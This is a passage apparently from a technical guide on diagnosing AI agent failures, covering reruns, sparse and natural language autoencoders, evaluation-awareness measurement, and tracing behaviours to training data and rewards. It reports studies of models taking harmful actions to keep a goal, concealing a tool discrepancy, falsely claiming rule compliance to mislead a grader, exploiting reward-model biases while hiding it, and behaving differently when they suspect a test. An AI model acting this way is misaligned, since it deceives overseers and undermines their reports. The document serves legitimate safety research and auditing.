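A cause established in one situation may be weaker or absent in another. Jaipersaud and Creager gave one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the same choices in eight formats. For each choice, the model could either do something harmful to preserve a goal it had been given, or refuse and lose the goal. Surrounding the choice with a fictional story made the model more likely to refuse. Having it respond with a tool call instead of free text raised the rate of harmful action, while making it discover the facts in a mailbox lowered the rate. The rate fell further when it had more to discover.

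Adding the fictional story changed the rates of harm more than the ranking, and the conflicts most likely to produce harm in a bare question of a few lines still tended to be the most likely. If that holds more widely, the company could use its reruns to learn which folders are riskiest, but it shouldn't expect the deletion rate in a reconstruction to match the rate in customers' accounts. Jaipersaud and Creager tested only one model, so their result is a reason to check other settings but doesn't provide a rule for converting rates between them.

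Results may not carry over to another model either, even a closely related one. In the funding-email scenario where Kimi K2.5 warned investors in 65 per cent of runs, DeepSeek v3.2 never did. Kimi K2 Thinking read the secret number from its file in 76.8 per cent of runs, compared with 6 per cent for Kimi K2.5. If the company replaces the model behind its office agent, it will need to rerun the experiments.

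## Reading the model's internal activity for causes

Counterfactual reruns may not show whether the office agent mistook the signed contracts for copies of their drafts or knowingly deleted them. The deletions look the same in both cases, and the agent's written reasoning may not mention either explanation. Its activations might still differ, because if the agent had recognised a signed contract, the numbers it computed before issuing the command would probably contain that information.

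A language model processes text in layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, often thousands long, for every token and passes these lists to the next layer. An investigator who has the weights and the recorded text can recompute the lists after an incident, so the log doesn't need to contain them. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident didn't have the weights, so they couldn't get this kind of evidence.

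People cannot interpret the numbers directly, so researchers have built several tools for this. Anthropic experimented with some of these tools, including attribution graphs, when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6 before release.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a separate neural network that takes in an activation, rewrites it as a much longer list of *features*, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list. If a is the activation, f₁, f₂ and so on are the features, and â is the rebuilt version, training minimises

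‖a − â‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …)

The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Each feature has a direction, a fixed pattern of numbers that it adds to the rebuilt activation when active. Researchers (or another model) work out what a feature stands for by reading the passages that activate it most, then write a label. At one of the office agent's file names, the active features might be labelled "legal documents" and "duplicate entries". OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder in this way to find a "misaligned persona" feature in GPT-4o.

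The typical error is to trust a feature's label too far. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a feature that researchers had linked to refusals using chat data, but that did not carry over when the same model read ordinary web text. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) notes that many different sets of features can rebuild the activations about equally well, and that automatic labels can score highly even on random structure. The feature labelled "duplicate entries" might actually respond to any list of similar names.

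### Latent attribution and steering

A feature can be active during a failure without contributing to it. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes how researchers at OpenAI looked for the features that do contribute. OpenAI had previously compared a model before and after a problematic round of training, then tested the features whose activity had changed most. That method required two closely related models, and the features that changed most did not necessarily cause the behaviour.

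The newer method needs only the faulty model. It starts with pairs of answers to the same prompt, one showing the unwanted behaviour and one not. For each feature, it estimates how much less likely the bad answer would be if the feature's strength in the prompt fell to its average level. Measuring this directly would mean running the model again for every feature, and the autoencoders typically have two million. The researchers use calculus instead. Let L be minus the logarithm of the answer's probability, and let g be the gradient of L, which gives the rate at which L changes as each number in the activation changes. If d is the feature's direction and ā is the average activation over many prompts, the rise in L from setting the feature to its average is approximately

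δ = −(g · d)((a − ā) · d)

Suppose L falls by 0.2 for each unit of the feature, and the feature is 3 units above its average. Then δ is 0.6, and without the extra 3 units the answer would be about 55 per cent as likely (e^−0.6). A single gradient calculation gives δ for every feature. The researchers average δ over the tokens of the prompt, subtract the good answer's average from the bad answer's, and average the difference over all the pairs. The subtraction reduces the influence of features that would make any answer to that prompt more likely.

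The approximation assumes that L keeps changing at the same rate over all 3 units, and it can be badly wrong if the effect levels off. The researchers therefore checked the top 100 features by *steering*, which means adding a direction to the model's activations, or subtracting it, at a chosen strength while the model writes. GPT-5 then graded the resulting answers.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing studied two faulty models. The first had been trained on inaccurate health information and misbehaved well beyond that topic. The second sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. They used 35 pairs of answers from the first model and 148 from the second. In both cases, suppressing many of the top features reduced the unwanted behaviour, and strengthening many of them produced it in a separate, well-behaved model. Features chosen by attribution had larger effects on average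 than those chosen by the older method.

The same feature ranked first for both models. It was most active in heated political argument, and steering with it produced aggressive, often violent rhetoric, so the researchers named it the "provocative" feature. Strengthening it increased misaligned behaviour by 53 per cent and undesirable validation by 40 per cent. These increases show that the feature can cause bad behaviour, but not that it did so in the faulty models. Tests that suppress the feature are better evidence for that.

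The company with the office agent could use this method if it had a suitable autoencoder. It already has the pairs, because some of the reruns with the original system prompt include a deletion and others don't.

Steering typically goes wrong by changing more than the investigator intended. A steering direction can mix several concepts, and pushing hard along it can make the model write nonsense. To avoid reading too much into small effects, Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared them with the effects of random features. Lee and colleagues note that the same steering can work on one input and fail on another.

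### Turning activations into sentences

A list of features still takes an expert to interpret. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that produces ordinary sentences. A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives a single activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only those paragraphs and tries to produce the original activation. Training rewards the pair for accuracy by minimising

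E‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is the activation, z is the text, R(z) is the reconstruction and E is the average over many activations. The idea is that text which lets the second copy recover the activation must contain much of the information in it.

The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 is perfect. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the reconstructions missed between a fifth and two-fifths of the variance. They also checked whether the two copies were passing information through a hidden code in the text. Paraphrasing the text, shuffling its points or translating it into French lowered the score only slightly, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

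However, the objective rewards statements that help the reconstruction, whether or not they are true, and false statements are this method's typical error. When the model read a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. The false statements were usually related to the passage, and statements about its general theme were more reliable than names or quotations. Statements that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Deleting a true statement tended to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual statement was true. The rate of false statements stayed roughly constant during training.

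An investigator wants statements about what the model believes or intends, but these can't be checked by reading the passage, as statements about the passage itself can. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their figures on false statements cover only statements about the passage. The verbaliser is also a full language model, so it could make inferences and describe something the activation doesn't contain. Its style comes partly from Claude Opus 4.5, which wrote the texts for the first stage of training by imagining what a model would be processing. The researchers say this introduced unknown biases.

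The method also takes a lot of compute. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and the researchers consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. An agent's log can easily exceed that, so an investigator has to choose which parts to examine.

### English prompts and Russian answers

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered in Russian, Arabic or another language when the whole prompt was in English. One prompt that got a Russian answer mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In the original prompt, the autoencoder's explanations referred to Russian at tokens before the word "vodka". They described the user as a native Russian speaker writing in a second language.

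The swap shows that the word wasn't necessary, though other cues may have masked its influence, as in the funding-email study.

The researchers then counted references to languages in the explanations for five transcripts, in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. References to the language of the eventual answer appeared well before the model wrote anything in it, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero, so they were unlikely to be random errors by the verbaliser. The pattern also suggested that the training data may have contained prompts that someone had translated into English, alongside answers left in the original language, which would have taught the model to look for faint signs of a user's "real" language. The researchers later found training examples of this kind.

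That finding is much better evidence than the explanations, because it doesn't depend on the autoencoder. Training a model without the faulty pairs would test more directly whether they caused the switching.

It is debatable how much the autoencoder contributed. When Karvonen and colleagues had two older models guess the cause from the behaviour alone, Claude Opus 4.1 ranked the faulty translations first in 9 of 10 attempts, and Claude Opus 4.5 in 3 of 10. An investigator with access to the training data could have searched it using such a guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reply, in effect, that unprompted evidence counts for more. Nobody had asked the verbaliser about Russian, whereas a tool that answers questions could have repeated what a leading question suggested. Both points seem right. The explanations gave the researchers a reason to take one hypothesis seriously, but a list of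 guesses might have led them to the same data.

### The model that ignored its calculator

The second case bears more directly on whether a model knew what it was doing. A user gave Opus 4.6 a simple arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a code tool. The testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The system prompt included a note that users could not see the tool's output, but also an instruction to report results accurately. Opus 4.6 answered 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned a different number.

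The model might have given this answer because it overlooked the tool's output, trusted its own arithmetic, or deliberately concealed the discrepancy. According to the autoencoder's explanations, the model had already worked out 491 while reading the question and returned to that figure when it answered. The explanations also mentioned deception and an incorrect result, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, not before. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive.

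Because the explanations could have been wrong, the researchers used *attribution graphs*. For one prompt and one completion, an attribution graph uses gradients, much as latent attribution does, to estimate how strongly each sparse-autoencoder feature contributed to the completion. It shows the features and their influences as a network. Here, a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active across the original problem, before the model had called the tool, and a feature for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's output. Both influenced the final answer, but the first did so more strongly.

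This agreement is useful because the two methods fail in different ways. A verbaliser can invent an explanation, but separately trained features would be unlikely to match it by chance. The graph supports only part of the explanation, though. It shows where 491 came from and that the tool's output had some influence, so the model had not simply overlooked that output, but it provides no evidence about whether the model meant to mislead anyone. A mislabelled feature or a poor gradient estimate will also make an attribution graph misleading, and a graph for one completion may not describe the next.

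The explanation makes a prediction that anyone with access to the model could test without reading activations. If Opus 4.6 reported 491 because it had already done the sum, it should be more likely to report the tool's figure when the sum is too hard to do without a tool. In all 20 attempts, Karvonen and colleagues' two older models proposed this cause first, without any internal evidence.

Internal evidence is more valuable when the visible record is misleading. While auditing a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic examined a training task that forbade the use of macros (short commands that stand for longer ones). The model used a macro anyway and added a line to its script stating that it hadn't. The explanations described this line as a way to mislead the grader, though the model's written output never mentioned one. If that reading is correct, the model knowingly broke the rule,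 and the office agent's company would want to know about anything similar in its own logs. But the reading is a claim about intention, which the method can't check against the text.

### Measuring awareness of a test

Evaluation awareness is hard to measure when a model doesn't mention it. In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one run, it chose not to blackmail him, and its reasoning didn't mention suspecting a test. But at several tokens, the autoencoder's explanations included phrases such as "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

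To turn such remarks into a rate, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and generated an explanation for each token. Another model then judged whether each explanation referred to a test. If any of the 50 did, the team counted the transcript as showing awareness of a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the automatic judge on 97 per cent.

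Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports how often the method detected a model's awareness of being tested. In a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, the method detected this awareness in 16 per cent of transcripts, although the model never mentioned a test. The rate was 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1 per cent in real conversations on Claude.ai from users who had allowed Anthropic to train on their data. In a smaller sample of 50 of Anthropic's own coding sessions, the method detected awareness in 2, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

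A transcript counts as aware if the judge flags the explanation of even one of its 50 sampled tokens, which makes the rates hard to interpret. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 explanation in 1,000, independently each time, it would mark about 5 per cent of transcripts as aware (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). The low rate on real conversations suggests that such errors are rare there, but they may be more common on test questions, which look like test questions whether or not the model thinks about that. The method can also miss awareness, as it did in the blackmail test, where it found less than the model had openly stated. This was partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long, but even tokens right next to an open statement gave explanations with no sign of awareness.

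Nobody can observe what the model believes, so nobody can check these rates against the truth. The researchers could only check that the measure moved in the right direction when something ought to have changed the belief. They compared tests with real use, and they also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more natural. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all 11, though several of the differences were within sampling error.

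They also steered the model, using a direction built from the difference between a prompt that said the model was being tested and a similar prompt that didn't. Measured awareness rose on all six evaluations they tried when they added the direction, and fell when they subtracted it. This shows that the explanations respond to something the researchers put there. A good measure has to do that, but it doesn't prove that the same thing is present when nobody adds it.

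Asking the model afterwards whether it had been in a test would take less work, but the question could make it notice clues it had missed, and a deceptive model might lie.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the measure is good for comparing tests with each other, but not for estimating how often a model believes it is in one. The office agent's company therefore couldn't use a rate of 16 per cent to discount 160 of its 1,000 clean trials. It would also need to know whether awareness had changed the agent's behaviour. Steering can help, because an investigator can suppress the representation of being in a test and see whether misbehaviour increases. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's system card as reporting modest increases in some kinds of misaligned behaviour after such suppression. This suggests that awareness had been restraining the model's misbehaviour, though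 the steering could also have disturbed something else. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 and recommended investigating evaluation awareness more deeply, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low.

### Finding a flaw that researchers planted

Researchers can make up for the lack of ground truth by putting a flaw into a model and seeing whether an investigator finds it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained to exploit the mistakes of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Its training data included documents about an invented University of Oxford paper listing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as favoring recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases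 and to hide that it was doing so. The investigator, an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to discover why the model behaved so oddly, not just list the oddities.

Without access to the training data, the agent succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with a natural language autoencoder and in under 3 per cent without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. A sparse autoencoder, for instance, could identify a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea of reward model mistakes that linked the chocolate to everything else. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and found explanations that connected the chocolate to known biases of reward models.

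An improvement of at least fourfold is impressive, but the agent still failed more than five times in six. It also had help that a real investigator wouldn't have, because the researchers knew from earlier work which layer of the model contained the idea of reward-model bias, and trained the autoencoder on that layer. An autoencoder trained on a later layer mentioned individual preferences but not reward models. The autoencoder also didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agent found.

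Searching the training data was the best baseline. An agent that could search only the pre-training documents often found the invented paper almost immediately, and the autoencoder gave it no advantage. Agents that could also search the later training data did worse, apparently because they assumed the cause was there and focused on it, and the autoencoder did help them. Internal tools therefore seem most useful to an investigator who can't get the training data or is looking in the wrong part of it.

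Success with planted flaws may not carry over to ordinary failures. In the CHIVE experiments on naturally occurring behaviour, the same kinds of tool did not help an AI agent predict the effects of edits. Karvonen and colleagues suggest this is because narrow training on a single quirk leaves traces that stand out, while a natural failure seldom does. When a model is hiding a secret word, for example, an investigator can list the concepts active as it begins its answer and pick out any that do not appear in the conversation. The parameter names that misled Gemma, by contrast, were already in the prompt, so a tool that only reports them adds little.

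The link between the names and the mistake may be absent from the activations, in which case investigators would need to trace the computation through the weights, or it may be present in a form that current tools don't reveal. Karvonen and colleagues leave both possibilities open. The office agent's failure is more like Gemma's than like the planted flaw, since nobody trained the agent to delete contracts.

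### When an internal explanation is good enough

Joshi and colleagues use a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to sort claims about a model's internals by the evidence they need. One such claim might be that a pattern of activations makes a model refuse harmful requests. If researchers have only observed that the pattern accompanies refusals, it may not cause them, because an earlier layer could be causing both. If changing the pattern changes the refusal rate, the pattern does influence refusals, at least on the prompts the researchers tried. A still stronger claim is that a certain change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it had complied with. To support that claim, an investigator has to specify what else stays fixed.

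Changing a pattern and seeing an effect also doesn't show that the pattern is *the* mechanism. The model may be able to produce the same behaviour in other ways, so a change that is enough to cause refusals may not be necessary for them. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. This was a pilot study that depended on how the researchers interpreted verbs such as "encodes", so it is better evidence of loose wording than of false results.

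The middle level of evidence is often enough to establish a contributing cause of an incident, even without proof of what would have happened on the day if that cause had been absent. If the company restores the folder, suppresses the suspected representation and finds that the agent deletes the contracts less often, it has shown that the representation contributed to the deletions in that situation.

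Lee and colleagues want explanations to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, which a single successful intervention can't establish. They judge that none of four common families of methods, including sparse autoencoders, currently meets all three standards. They imagine a translation model whose training data includes only male doctors. One of its neurons is active whenever the model produces a masculine word for a doctor. The neuron might represent "doctor", which would make the translations biased, or just "male". Both interpretations fit every sentence in the training data, and switching the neuron off would have the same effect under either. Only new sentences, about women doctors or men in other jobs, can show which is right.

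Some researchers think this requirement is too strict. On the pragmatic view, which Joshi and colleagues attribute to Nanda and others, success at well-chosen practical tasks is enough to validate a tool, whether or not it reveals the true mechanism. Joshi and colleagues answer that success on one task is a reason for confidence on another only if it rules out explanations that would work on the first and fail on the second. The difference is small for an incident investigator, since both sides would want to see the tool succeed on new cases.

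An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues does better on the first of these tests than on the second. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number after a system prompt stating that even numbers earned a reward. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then took the autoencoder's explanation, changed "reward" to "penalty", and had the reconstructor turn both versions back into activations. When they added the difference to the model's activations at a single token, the model gave odd numbers much more often. Adding a random direction had less effect. The edit changed only the explanation's description of the reward, without telling the model to choose odd numbers, so this is good evidence that the explanation had captured something the model was using. But the original behaviour changed with small details of the prompt, and it did not appear to recur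 on Anthropic's public service. A similar edit to the model's plan for a rhyme worked only about half the time.

The office agent's company could put its own explanation through both tests. Suppose a natural language autoencoder repeatedly produces the word "duplicate" just before the agent deletes a signed contract. The company could edit the explanation to read "signed original", steer the agent with the difference and rerun it a few hundred times, with random directions as a control. If deletions fell, the company could then test the agent on new folders. If the explanation is right, the agent will delete contracts whose names resemble those of their drafts and keep contracts with unrelated names. If it deletes both at the same rate, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

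## Tracing a failure back to training

Suppose the company's experiments confirm that the office agent deletes signed contracts when their names resemble those of drafts. The company then knows what triggers the deletions, but not why the model relies on file names instead of opening the files. To find out, someone has to look at how the developer trained the model.

### Triggers and training causes

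A *trigger* is a feature of the situation that makes a given model more likely to show a behaviour. A *training cause* is something in the model's training, such as a set of examples or a reward, without which the model would have been less prone to the behaviour. An investigator can find a trigger with counterfactual reruns. To find a training cause, the investigator compares how models with different training behave in the same situation.

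OLMo 2, an open model developed by AllenAI, shows why the difference matters for repairs. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, found that it refused harmful requests but sometimes complied if the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as "no more than 50 words". Safety tests usually present harmful requests without such additions, so the model could pass them and still fail in ordinary use. Blocking harmful requests with word limits would have achieved little, because the possible triggers were almost endless. Asking for formal English or for only exclamation marks, for example, had a similar effect. However, much of the behaviour came from a limited set of bad training examples.

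Some repairs, such as a backup, work even if the developer doesn't know what in training caused the failure. But the developer needs to know the cause if the failure has too many triggers to list, or if the next model will go through the same training.

### Dating the change

Developers save copies of a model's weights during training, called checkpoints. An investigator can run the same prompts on successive checkpoints to see when a behaviour appeared. If B(Mₜ) is the rate of the behaviour at checkpoint t, the change at that step is

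ΔB = B(Mₜ) − B(Mₜ₋₁)

and the investigator looks for steps where ΔB exceeds a set threshold. Ciaperoni, Di Vece and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Behavioral Shifts in Large Language Models Requires a Comparative Approach*, give a hypothetical example in which three versions of a medical assistant recommend urgent help in 80, 90 and 20 per cent of emergencies. The drop comes at the last step, which in their example was a new prompt and not further training. An investigator who searched the training data for its cause would be wasting their time.

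Training did make OLMo 2 more likely to comply with some harmful requests. Its developers first used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and then direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which it learns to favour one answer in a pair over the other. Xiao and Aranguri gave the checkpoints from before and after DPO 120 harmful requests with added instructions and sampled 100 answers to each. The earlier checkpoint almost never complied, while the later one gave a harmful answer 7.63 per cent of the time.

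Identifying the training stage in which a behaviour changed narrows the search, but anything that happened in that stage could still be the cause. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) found that models' tendency to invent citations varied with the stage of post-training, and that a cue in the prompt raised it far more in post-trained models than in base ones. A reward that favoured answers with citations could explain this, but so could a general willingness to follow instructions, since a model that complies with "cite sources" but can't look any up will make them up. The paper says that its comparison doesn't identify the reward responsible. It also warns that a model released as a base checkpoint may not behave like one, which would make it an unreliable baseline.

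Behaviours that seem related may need to be traced through training separately. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compared early and late reinforcement-learning checkpoints of OpenAI's o3. Reasoning about tests and graders increased, as Schoen and Nitishinskaya had also found, but the model still rarely recognised a test and openly chose against the stated grader.

A change in behavior may also be a side effect of training in general. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, pushed three models towards each of 24 traits and measured changes in the other 23. On average, the other traits moved about a quarter as far as the targeted trait. Some of that movement was the same whichever trait the researchers targeted. Ciaperoni and colleagues therefore recommend placebo controls, which could mean comparing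 the suspect training with equally long training on unrelated data. Hunter and colleagues ran each condition only once, so some of the side effects they measured may be noise.

### Searching the data and auditing the rewards

Once investigators know which stage of training to examine, they can search that stage's data for examples of the behaviour. One such search found the faulty translation pairs behind Opus 4.6's answers in Russian. This method works best when the behaviour includes something easy to search for, such as a particular word or language, but finding examples doesn't prove that they had any effect.

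In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and a reward signal, often a score from another model, determines which kinds of answer become more likely. To audit a reward, the investigator collects many answers to the same task, divides them by whether they show the suspect feature, and compares the two groups' average scores. The task has to be the same because some tasks might lead to both the feature and high scores. If answers with the feature score higher, the reward was probably encouraging it. But those answers may also be better in some other way, so for a stricter audit the investigator would remove the feature, leave the rest of the answer unchanged, and score it again. For the office agent, the developer could check whether runs that skipped opening files received higher rewards than runs that opened them.

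### Ranking the training examples

*Training-data attribution* is meant to rank the examples in a dataset by how much each contributed to a behaviour. In principle, an investigator could remove one example, retrain the model, measure the change, and repeat this for every other example. OLMo 2's DPO data contains 378,341 pairs of answers, and each would need its own retraining run.

Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. They come from the statistics of the 1970s, and Koh and Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017. If z is a training example, t is the faulty output and L is the loss (the error that training reduces), giving z slightly more weight in training changes the loss on t at a rate of about

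−∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Each ∇L is a gradient with respect to the model's weights. H describes how the slope of the total training loss changes around the trained model. A negative result means giving z more weight in training would have made the faulty output more likely. Roughly, the failure is traced to z if training on z moves the weights in the same direction as training on t would.

A large model has billions of weights, so these gradients take a lot of computation and storage, and each example changes any one weight only very slightly. Later studies found the estimates fragile and inaccurate in large networks. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) responds with representation gradient tracing, which takes the gradient with respect to the model's activations instead of its weights. The method gives every example a signature made of two lists of numbers. The first is the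 activation at the last token of the prompt, which summarises the request. The second is the gradient at the first token of the response, which indicates how the activation would have to change to produce that response. The method then computes the faulty output's signature and ranks the training examples by their *cosine similarity* to it, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

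Li and colleagues tested this by planting harmful examples in ordinary training data. With the model Llama-3-8B, all 100 top-ranked examples were planted, compared with 45 per cent for the next-best method and about 22 per cent for influence functions. Planting the examples meant the researchers knew the right answer, but it also made the task easier, because harmful requests stand out among ordinary ones and the model trained on them misbehaved in every test.

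Xiao and Aranguri's case is harder, because nobody had put the bad examples into OLMo 2's data on purpose. They compared activations, without using gradients. For each of 150 prompts that set off the behaviour, they ran the pre-DPO checkpoint on a harmful answer and a harmless one, then subtracted the harmless answer's average activation from the harmful answer's. They averaged these differences to get a direction for the behaviour. They did the same subtraction for every training pair (preferred answer minus rejected answer) and ranked the pairs by cosine similarity to that direction. Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for having a language model judge every pair.

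The top-ranked pairs were mostly harmful requests where the "preferred" answer complied and the "rejected" one refused. The developers had collected answers from 20 language models, used GPT-4o to score them, and labeled the highest-scoring answer as preferred. GPT-4o had evidently sometimes scored compliance above refusal.

### Retraining without the suspected cause

A high ranking is a reason to suspect a training pair, but it doesn't prove that the pair caused the failure. The strongest test is to retrain the model without the suspected cause. Xiao and Aranguri did this, starting from the checkpoint before DPO. In one version they removed the 30,000 top-ranked pairs, and in another they swapped the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs. As a control, they made the same changes to 30,000 random pairs.

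| Change to 30,000 pairs | Harmful answers, top-ranked pairs | Harmful answers, random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.63% | 7.63% |
| Remove them | 2.86% | 6.67% |
| Swap preferred and rejected | 1.66% | 4.96% |

The top-ranked pairs were clearly a contributing cause. Xiao and Aranguri report that swapping them cut the rate by 78 per cent, but swapping random pairs also cut it by about a third. Compared with the random swap, the reduction is 67 per cent. Removing 3,000, 12,000 or 30,000 random pairs led to rates of 6.78, 8.18 and 6.67 per cent, so a difference of about one percentage point between two retrained models is within the noise.

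The activation method wasn't always the best, either. When the researchers removed only 3,000 pairs, it reduced harmful answers to 5.13 per cent, while a ranking by a language model's judgements of toxicity reduced them to 3.48 per cent. A variant of the activation method picked out four of the source models, and removing all their data gave the lowest rate, 1.17 per cent. Nothing the researchers tried eliminated the behaviour. Swapping labels also lowered the model's score on a maths test from 72.5 to about 68 per cent.

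A developer can test a reward in the same way. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model learned from the scores of a judge that preferred one animal to another, and picked up the preference even though the judge was scoring only things like numbers or syllables. To isolate the cause, the researchers had a second judge, with a different preference, score every answer too. If c is the average of the two scores and s is half the difference between them, the reward is

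r = c + αs

The reward r is the first judge's score when α is 1, and only the part common to both judges when α is 0. Setting α to 0 removed the transfer in both set-ups tested, although training changed the model just as much overall. The part specific to the first judge made up only a few per cent of the reward's variance, so even a small bias in a reward can pass on a trait.

Retraining is so expensive that Xiao and Aranguri studied only one behaviour in depth. A developer of a much larger model could rerun just the suspect training stage, or experiment on a smaller model, though the smaller model's results would not perfectly predict the larger one's. Hunter and colleagues predicted the side effects of fine-tuning in one model from those in other models, and their predictions had a correlation of 0.71 with the actual effects.

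Outsiders can rarely trace a failure this way. Xiao and Aranguri chose OLMo because it was the only recent, competitive open model family whose developer had released the post-training data and intermediate checkpoints. If the office agent's company licenses its model from an outside developer, it will have to ask that developer to investigate.

### Where OpenAI's goblins came from

Developers of closed models seldom publish investigations of this kind, but OpenAI published one about a harmless habit. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how OpenAI looked for the cause.

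In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins and asked for those words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since GPT-5.1's launch, and "gremlin" by 52 per cent, which didn't seem especially alarming. The increase was bigger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated the source.

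#### The Nerdy personality

ChatGPT users could choose a personality called "Nerdy", whose system prompt included instructions to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its goblin mentions. Its rate of goblin mentions per response was therefore about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT ((66.7/2.5) ÷ (33.3/97.5) ≈ 78).

OpenAI used these figures to argue that the models had not picked up a broad internet trend, which it reasoned should have spread more evenly. The blogger andreea, in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, calls this reasonable but not enough, because internet culture could have supplied the vocabulary. That seems right, since a word might become common online, enter the training data, and then become more frequent in the models' output mainly where a reward favoured it.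 The concentration also doesn't prove that training was involved, because a prompt that asks for playful language might lead any model to mention goblins.

OpenAI's stronger evidence came from a reward audit. It used Codex, its coding agent, to help compare answers from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score the creature answers higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets, compared with the roughly half expected if the creature words made no difference. The post doesn't report how much higher the scores were or separate the effect of the creature words from that of the playful writing around them.

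#### Goblins without the prompt

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so the audit didn't explain why other users were also getting goblins. OpenAI tracked goblin mentions during training with and without the prompt. The rate was much lower without it, but both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from responses with the prompt to responses without it.

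Later research makes this more believable. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tried to tie misaligned behaviour to contexts that contained a special marker, and found that the behaviour could still appear without the marker. The side effects that Hunter and colleagues measured are also consistent with it, though they were between traits rather than between prompts. But these studies show only that such transfer can happen. Something else in training, perhaps a second reward for vivid metaphors, could also have caused the parallel rise by encouraging goblins everywhere. The audit is some evidence against this, because it singled out the Nerdy reward.

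OpenAI also proposes a feedback loop that could have strengthened the habit. The reward favours playful answers, some of which mention goblins, so the model writes about goblins more often. OpenAI then reuses some of the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the model trained on them becomes even more likely to use the word. A habit reinforced this way could continue after the original reward was removed. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also overrepresented, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

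#### The rise in GPT-5.5

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped, as they should when a trigger is removed. If Nerdy's users had then seen goblin mentions only as often as everyone else, the total would have fallen by about two-thirds.

GPT-5.5 never launched with Nerdy, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI left Nerdy responses out of the comparison. The tendency therefore appeared without the Nerdy prompt, and retiring the setting hadn't removed it. The feedback loop would explain this, but GPT-5.5 had also started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the Nerdy reward may also have reinforced the tendency directly. The post doesn't report how much each contributed.

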